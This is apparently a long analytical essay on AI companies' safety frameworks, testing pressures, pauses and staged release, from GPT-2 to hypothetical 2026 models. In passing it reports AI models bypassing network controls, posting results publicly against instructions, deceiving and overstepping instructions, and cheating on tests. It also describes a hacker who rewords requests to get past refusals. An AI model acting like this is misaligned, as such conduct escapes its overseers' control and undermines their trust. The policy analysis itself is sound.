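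The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, with or without the committee. The chief executive is responsible for both the company's revenue and the decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the board can review that decision and the board can reverse it.

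### Astra under three sets of rules

OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. When it wrote the framework in 2025, it expected to update the document before any model got this far. But it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework never defined what a Critical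 standard would contain, so OpenAI had to write the most demanding part of its rules when it already had the model. Without that definition, it is defensible to argue either that the rule required a complete stop or that the new controls were the missing standard.

Anthropic's rules would have treated Astra differently. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage work they are trusted with, and for AI that automates research. It has none for hacking, so it didn't require Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. A model like Astra, used widely inside the company, would probably fall under the sabotage threshold. For such models, Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report describing the model's abilities, Anthropic's monitoring and the remaining risk.

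Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic also lists recommendations for the whole industry that are stricter than its own plans, which it uses as a guide but doesn't promise to follow if other companies don't.

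Google DeepMind's rules are closer in form to OpenAI's. According to METR, version 3.0 is built around "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. It covers hacking, among other areas, and sets conditions for halting both release and development. Astra would therefore have counted as a hacking risk under both companies' rules, but only OpenAI's require a halt at "Critical".

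The three companies' rules are closer on biological weapons, but they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds depend on how much a model helps people with only basic training, and Anthropic calls for protections at least as strong as those it built for Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind's first level depends on whether a model's help to people with low to medium resources adds to expected harm at a severe scale. A model that greatly improved novices' written plans but rarely led to success in a laboratory might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

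### Exceptions for careless rivals

Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that kind of capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributes the clause to growing competitive pressure to deploy quickly.

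If a rival sells a model that will write attacks for anyone, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI's refusals then prevent less harm but still annoy honest customers. OpenAI could respond by blocking only the worst requests and still be more careful than the rival. But the rival may later fix or withdraw its model. Attackers would then have only OpenAI's model to turn to, with its weakened safeguards, and the clause doesn't oblige OpenAI to restore the old ones.

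A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk already created by other companies' models. OpenAI must announce a change it makes under the clause, but not when this factor changes the outcome of an ordinary judgement.

The idea of an exception is older than OpenAI's clause. Painter recalls that METR's first proposal let a company continue if it believed the danger from AI was already intolerable and that pausing would make it worse. The company would have to tell the authorities how serious the situation was, call for government intervention, and be open with its staff and the public. Anthropic's policy keeps part of this. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models are just as risky, it must publish its comparison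 with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's rules were stricter than OpenAI's are now. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that the first version, in 2023, implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

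Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless or has safeguards that outsiders can't assess. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice to its managers.

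Anthropic made the change because it believes the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one company stopped and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone.

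This argument is strongest when rivals are close behind, less careful and unlikely to stop. It has little bearing on a pause of a few weeks by a company with a lead of several months. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears hasn't yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before it was forced to.

Critics reply that a safety rule is of little use if companies drop it as soon as it becomes expensive. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company founded for safety would end up maximising profit. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it bound no other company, and that the remedy is common standards that companies don't write themselves.

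Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the old promise, objected that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A positive test result could have forced a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building, so everyone with a stake in the company had a reason to hope for a negative one. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

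If Karnofsky is right, a stricter framework can make the research behind it less honest, because a bad result brings a larger penalty. But if the framework has no penalty, managers are free to ignore the result. Outside testers with no stake in the result would ease the problem if they had enough time and access to do the work.

### Did the companies follow their own rules?

The main dispute of 2026 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High for hacking. For such models, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). According to Gallagher, OpenAI's safety report acknowledged on page 29 that the measures in place might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work towards a goal for long periods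 without direction, an ability it had no robust way to test. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

The framework's wording mostly supports the critics. The line that requires these safeguards for large-scale use inside the company mentions no second condition. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the next column of the same table mentions long-range autonomy in explaining why a hacking model would be dangerous. OpenAI's practical argument is weaker, because if it couldn't tell whether the model had long-range autonomy, the cautious course was to assume that it did. No independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

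Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, and describes two further disputes. One concerns Google, whose framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

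The other dispute involved xAI, whose rules barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rules, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

These cases differ in seriousness. OpenAI disclosed the gap in its own report and Google says it ran more tests, while xAI set a numerical limit and exempted the first model that exceeded it. But in all three, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its rule meant. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed to a related gap in 2025. The framework wasn't "much of a commitment" because it listed possible safeguards but generally didn't specify how confident the company had to be that they worked.

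### Less time for testing

A company can follow its framework fully and still learn too little about a model if it rushes the tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models, from months to days in some cases. In its framework, updated the same month, OpenAI argued for quicker tests on the grounds that advances in training let it improve models more often, so it needed automated evaluations that could keep up, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check them.

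Outside testers reported the same pressure more than a year later. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that some had days to study a model instead of the weeks they once had. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they ran out of requests before they could finish a thorough test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side."

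In an example from Bova and colleagues, testers had an 8% chance of missing a model that had crossed a threshold. By their formula, if the detection rate is proportional to testing time, cutting testing from three weeks to three days would raise that chance to about 70%. Real tests don't scale so neatly, since most of the easy discoveries come early, but the most worrying abilities often take the longest to draw out.

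Besides developers' haste, testing suffers because it has become more expensive as models have improved, and because models increasingly cheat on tests or recognise them. One client asked EquiStamp, a company that Chris Canal runs, for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed this and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

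The remedy may be to start testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model that acts against its makers' wishes will do harm during training or internal tests, before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each step from training to internal use to release. These reviews would make a short final test less worrying, but they help outside testers only if the company gives them access at the earlier stages.

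### What the companies gave up

In the second half of 2026, both companies accepted delays that are hard to reconcile with the view that a company can't risk slowing down alone.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
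| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | No end date given | To gather more evidence that models behave as intended |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had bypassed network controls and gained limited internet access |
| October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | Poor results on tests of the model's behaviour |
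| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | To strengthen safeguards; not a response to an incident |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to that post, the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. The September incident appears in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's safety document of 18 November. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might wrongly stop customers' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

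GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company giving up a launch because of test results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone than its predecessors to deception and to overstepping its instructions in pursuit of a task. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The setback was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), one day before OpenAI published its account of how safety requirements were slowing its releases.

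Anthropic's delay was also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. But the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety, was moving more than 100 other employees, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI says its pause set it back competitively and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. So companies can pause alone for days or weeks and stay near the front. Nobody has tested a pause of a year, which is closer to what Anthropic's old promise might have required.

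### The money at stake

Anthropic's delay is more striking because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it 11 days after the company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. UA.News reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, up from $30 billion in April, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. It also had obligations of nearly $901 billion through 2045, about 11 times that revenue. Its shares fell below their $83 starting price within a week.

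With commitments on that scale, Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing for many years, and it probably can't sustain that growth with ageing models. California's penalty for a company that breaks its own published framework is trivial by comparison, at most $1 million per violation, or less than seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate.

Anthropic didn't lose six weeks of revenue by postponing a training run, because its existing models stayed on the market. It would lose revenue later if its next model arrived after a rival's and customers had already switched. A shareholder who wants the company to last may also prefer the delay, since a catastrophe traced to its model could cost far more. CoinGape reports that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether managers would put safety ahead of growth. The November delays are some evidence that managers did so, at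 least for a few weeks.

### Which pressures would remain without the research

Most of the haste described here comes from pressures that would exist even if nobody tested models for dangerous abilities. Companies would still compete for customers and owe money for computing power, and Anthropic would still have shareholders. Faster training methods would still produce new models every few months, and governments would still want strong domestic AI companies for national security.

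Some pressures exist only because companies have release rules and tests. Karnofsky's colleagues would have felt no pressure to find a dangerous ability absent if no rule had attached consequences to its presence, and there would be no pressure to shorten tests if there were no tests. In both cases, research on dangerous capabilities created an obstacle to launch, which then came under commercial pressure.

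The frameworks can also help before any threshold is crossed. Painter has seen companies put more people and money into security once they had written down the capability that would require it. Managers realised that security could one day delay their next model.

The exceptions for rivals are the only part of these rules where hazard research could itself add pressure to deploy. OpenAI can't confirm that a competitor's unsafeguarded model has reached High without evidence of what that model can do, which will usually come from capability tests. A published finding about a careless company could therefore give a more careful one grounds to relax its rules. Similarly, Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads ends when it learns that a competitor has caught up, and it could learn this from a rival's test results.

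## Staged release

After a company decides that its rules permit a launch, it must still decide how quickly to widen access. Companies that release a model in stages hope to learn from a small audience what their own tests missed, while any damage is still limited. Sceptics expect them to proceed to full release whatever they learn, which would make the stages little more than a slow launch. Who is right in each case depends on what the company expands at each stage, what it monitors, what would make it stop and how much it can undo.

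### How a company designs the stages

A developer can publish a weak version of a model first and stronger ones later. This keeps the most capable version private for longer, but the weak version may lack the ability that worries the developer, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that later versions are safe. A developer can instead give the full model to a few users and then expand access. Those early users have the real model, but the company picks people it trusts, who are the least likely to misuse it. A company can also add features in stages, for example by selling a chatbot before a version that can run programs unattended. For very risky systems, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* raises the possibility of keeping the model private and releasing tools or technologies it has developed.

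*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide which people and organisations get early access. The board would bring in a wider range of uses than a developer might think of. Auditors would also have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report, which is the weakness Alfour saw in today's evaluators.

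No standard exists for how long a stage should last. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and a company under commercial pressure may not wait that long. A stage also needs a stopping rule that specifies what result would halt the next step and who has the authority to halt it. Without such a rule, a company has to judge the evidence after it has planned the launch.

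A company can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights. Özcan and colleagues add that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further. A model's output can be just as hard to retrieve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model found a faster way to train small language models and posted it to a public contest, despite instructions to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

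### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI ran the first large trial of staged release with GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, for example in fake news, impersonation and spam. The company wasn't sure this was the right decision, and it knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

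In its February announcement, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model and promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months, but it gave no plan for releasing the model in stages. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next size of the model.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
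| February | 124 million parameters | The full model was too open to abuse to publish |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | Partners were studying the full model, and their findings could change the plan |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

In May, OpenAI said that before the second step it had considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would replicate the model, what misuse had come to light, and how much demand there was for good uses. It didn't say what result on any of these would stop the next release.

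OpenAI recruited four partners to study GPT-2. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on measuring bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the model's text after further training. In one Cornell group, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote in August that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

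By November, similar research had become a reason to release the full model. Readers in the Cornell study gave it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI wrote that the small increase over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release. The increase over the 355-million version, published in May, was 0.84, more than four times as large. Comparing each stage only with the one before it hides the total increase, and OpenAI's later reasoning about gpt-oss has the same weakness.

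Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had said that a partner's findings could change the plan, but never which findings would.

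The lack of visible misuse was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had published the weights at every stage, so people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where the company couldn't see them. It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. By releasing the model in stages by size, OpenAI learned a good deal about the text it could produce but much less about how people used it.

### What the delay achieved

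Other groups replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was staging its release, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Some groups cooperated by withholding models of their own. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, chose not to release its large version, and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of its own model. Connor Leahy, whose *Addendum* describes training a model of GPT-2's full size, decided against publishing the model after talking to people who disagreed with him. He also found that it performed significantly worse than the original.

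Other researchers did not wait for OpenAI to release the full GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no language modelling experience had reproduced it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They put their version online before OpenAI released its own, reasoning that many people could do the same and that language models themselves were the best tools for detecting generated text. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success. Larger models than GPT-2 were also public by November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field an example of a complete staged release, but by then holding back the full model offered very little protection.

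Nobody knows how much abuse the nine-month delay of the full GPT-2 release prevented, because it is impossible to observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. The delay did produce partner studies, a detector, and a legal agreement that other organisations could copy when sharing unreleased models. The partners' studies might have stopped the release, but one of them provided an argument for it.

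### The critics of 2019

Most of the academic reaction was hostile. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised the complaints of language researchers, who thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to get media attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. This criticism was fair in February, when OpenAI had published sample texts and a list of possible abuses but no study of whether anyone could carry them out. The partners studied that question later.

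In *Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) made the most developed case against withholding GPT-2. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies, but that deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Almost everyone can doctor a photograph, for example, so people have learned to doubt photographs. He also thought the model was too incoherent to be dangerous, citing a story in which its unicorns had one horn and then four. He later corrected part of this after learning that he had linked to the wrong samples and that GPT-2's unselected output was much closer to the published stories.

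Zhang's argument works better for fake text than for hacking, because knowing that a model can find flaws in software doesn't repair the software. He accepted that a short delay might be sensible and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. A fixed date prevents indefinite secrecy, but it also commits the company to releasing the model regardless of what researchers find in the meantime.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement and later moved to Anthropic. Looking back, Clark thought that forecasts of AI harms tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters are poor at judging when, on what scale and how severely. This makes any staged release difficult, because a company has to choose how long to wait before it knows whether the harm is months or decades away.

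### Iterative deployment

OpenAI later made gradual release its general policy, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases each new model, watches how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* justifies this as a way to avoid having only one chance to get powerful AI right, and to let people and governments adapt while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI also wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because its releases were speeding up an unsafe race, but it didn't describe how it would recognise the shift.

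The doctrine assumes that AI improves gradually. In its post on safety and alignment, OpenAI says it used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. The only way to prepare for such a jump would be to treat weak systems with far more caution than they warranted, which is how the company now describes its handling of GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

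Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who helped write the 2019 posts, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the model's gradual release had already been iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The record supports him. In May 2019, OpenAI wrote that the stages would give people time to assess the models and let the company evaluate the effects of each release, which is very close to what it now recommends. If the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, a manager who wants to hold back a new model today has a harder case to make.

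GPT-2's stages, however, led to the full release of a single model and then ended, whereas iterative deployment continues with each new product. Iterative deployment usually involves hosted models, so OpenAI can see how people use them and change them after release. But lessons from one model apply to the next only to the extent that the two are similar. Claude Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking than its predecessor that Anthropic could not have prepared for it by watching customers use the older model.

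OpenAI's best evidence for its approach comes from internal use of a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Staff with limited access saw it act in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then let a limited group use the model again. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI chose the situations and graded the results, so the replay is weak evidence of how safe the model became. The pause is stronger evidence that a small first stage can expose a fault in time to act on it.

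### When a trial is worth the wait

A simple calculation shows what a stage has to achieve. Suppose a new model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 10 a month to society, and a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it costs 150 a month. Releasing it at once is worth:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 9 − 15 = −6 a month

Society would do better without the model. Now suppose the company runs a trial and cancels the release if the trial shows that the model is harmful. The trial catches a share d of harmful models and never condemns a safe one. Release after the trial is then worth:

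9 − 15 × (1 − d)

If the trial catches 80% of harmful models, the expected net benefit of release is 9 − 3 = 6 a month. If it catches 20%, the net benefit is 9 − 12 = −3. The trial must catch 40% to break even. Release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is harmful is below 6.25%. Passing the better trial lowers that chance from 10% to about 2%, but passing the worse one lowers it only to about 8%.

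If a company moves to the next stage whatever the trial finds, the result is the same as with a trial that catches nothing. The company releases the harmful models along with the safe ones, the value stays at −6 a month, and the trial changes only when the losses begin. Trials can also wrongly reject safe models. If the better trial rejected a fifth of them, the value of release would fall from 6 to 4.2.

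The result changes again if the company can withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful. Suppose the harm becomes obvious after one month of general release. The table shows the total value over a year, assuming a one-month trial with no effects of its own.

| Choice | The company can withdraw the model | Nobody can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 93 | −72 |
| Trial that catches 20%, then release | 87 | −33 |
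| Trial that catches 80%, then release | 96 | 66 |

For a model that the company can withdraw, the good trial adds only 3 to the year's total, and the poor one is worse than no trial. For published weights, the good trial is worth 138 more than immediate release, while the poor one leaves society worse off than if the company had never published. These numbers assume that the harm done in a month is limited. If the first month could include a pandemic, the results for a model that can be withdrawn would be much closer to those for published weights.

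*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a more general version of this problem, in which many sectors can adopt a new technology while society learns about its risks. In the model, the best path of adoption is gradual and convex, meaning it starts slowly and speeds up. As in the example, the technology looks less likely to be harmful as time passes without disaster, so wider use becomes worth the risk.

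*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the later version, this happens when the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A technology that is improving quickly would then do more harm if it went wrong, so it is more valuable to learn whether it is safe before adopting it. Commercially, rapid progress usually has the opposite effect and makes companies hurry.

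In this model, firms adopt at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage they cause. In the worked example, a company that had to pay for only a tenth of the harm would value immediate release at 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 a month, while society would lose 6 a month. The trial that catches 80% of harmful AI models would raise the monthly value to the company only to 8.7. If that trial took two months and nobody could withdraw the AI model after release, the company would earn more over a year by skipping the trial (90 against 87), but society would lose 72 instead of gaining 60. Acemoglu and Lensman found that a uniform rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't solve the problem, which suggests that rules should be stricter where harm would be greater.

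Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they find out about harms mainly by watching people use AI, slower adoption also means slower learning, and speeding up is generally better because problems appear sooner. This is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. The table suggests that learning from use works well for harms that a company can see quickly and reverse, such as a chatbot's bad advice on a hosted service, but badly for open weights and for dangers such as biological weapons, where the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe.

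### Adaptation buffers

Staged release can also give people outside the company time to adapt. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an adaptation buffer and defines it as the gap between frontier models and the models that everyone can get. During that gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

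Toner's argument starts from two trends in cost. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. GPT-2 is an example of the second trend. The Brown University students needed about $50,000 of computing in 2019, and by 2024 Willison put the cost of training a model of that class at around $20. A government can therefore hope to track who is at the frontier, but it can't permanently stop a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from spreading. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium each year, so that inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

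Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed stopping the spread of misusable models by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She is open to these measures as a way to gain time but objects to relying on them indefinitely, because the surveillance would have to become more invasive as the models became easier to build.

Developers can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models private and delaying equivalent open releases, which makes it end later. Researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting which dangerous abilities are coming, and this is where dangerous-capability research helps most directly. Toner gives the example of trials that measure how much models help people make biological weapons. She judged that the buffer against novices creating known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that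 its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help.

She doesn't promise this will be enough. Progress could be so fast that several threats arrive together, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doesn't apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control, since society has no experience of adapting to those.

### How long the buffer lasts

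In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were roughly six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the general lag in 2024 at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The new figure is near the bottom of that range, but it covers only one field, so it doesn't prove that the lag has shrunk.

By this estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, would appear between early October and early November. The true date could differ by months, because the estimate uses an average lag in cybersecurity, and a particular skill, such as building complete attacks, may become widely available earlier or later than the average.

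In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June by the legal and security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) argued that restricting access to models like Mythos 5 had become pointless. He cited an independent evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5, which found that it was competitive with closed models released only one or two months earlier on structured hacking tasks. He also described a hacker in Ethiopia with modest skills who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request. Uren thought that a model running on a home computer could now do the same work. He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5, and to spend less effort restricting access.

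Uren's evidence is persuasive for routine break-ins but weaker for discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict its model. The evaluators found that Kimi 2.5 was worse at this than its closed rivals. The Ethiopian case involved hosted models with poor safeguards, so it shows that those safeguards failed but is little evidence that restricting a much stronger model would be useless. Uren is probably right that the restriction can't last, but the defensive work he recommends takes time, and a few months of restriction is one way to provide it.

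New results from Landolt and colleagues help explain why a temporary head start can still be worthwhile. They compared the release of five successive models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. When attackers and defenders both had the newest model, attacks became more frequent as the models improved, rising from 0.27 to 0.34 in their simulation, yet the defenders' overall position barely changed. The defenders' position depended instead on the gap between the two sides, and a head start for defenders preserves that gap even if the previous generation is free to download. Open weights therefore shorten each head start without making the next one worthless. If an open-weight model ever matched the best closed model on the day the closed model came out, staged release could not give defenders an advantage.

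Whether six or seven months is long enough depends on the defender. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used private access to find and patch flaws, and suggests that they might have needed only a few weeks. Companies like these write their own software and can send updates straight to customers. A hospital with ten-year-old equipment, or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in their spare time, may need much longer.

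Biological dangers are harder to prepare for, because vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for spotting outbreaks take years to build, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out. If a company discovers such a danger only in a finished model, a short staged release won't help much. In biology, the useful part of the buffer comes from early warning. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant uplift for novices, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the warnings came before the full ability did.

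### Whether each stage makes the next harder to stop

Every stage also brings in customers who complain when a company stops. GPT-2 offers some direct evidence of this pressure. In May 2019, OpenAI listed strong demand for beneficial uses among the factors in deciding whether to publish the next size of the model. By July, developers had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, and a website let anyone try the public versions. The early stages created some of the demand that OpenAI weighed in favour of later ones. Anthropic's path from Project Glasswing to the public sale of Fable 5 looks similar. When the US government made Anthropic cut off access in June, the company objected partly because so many people were using the product.

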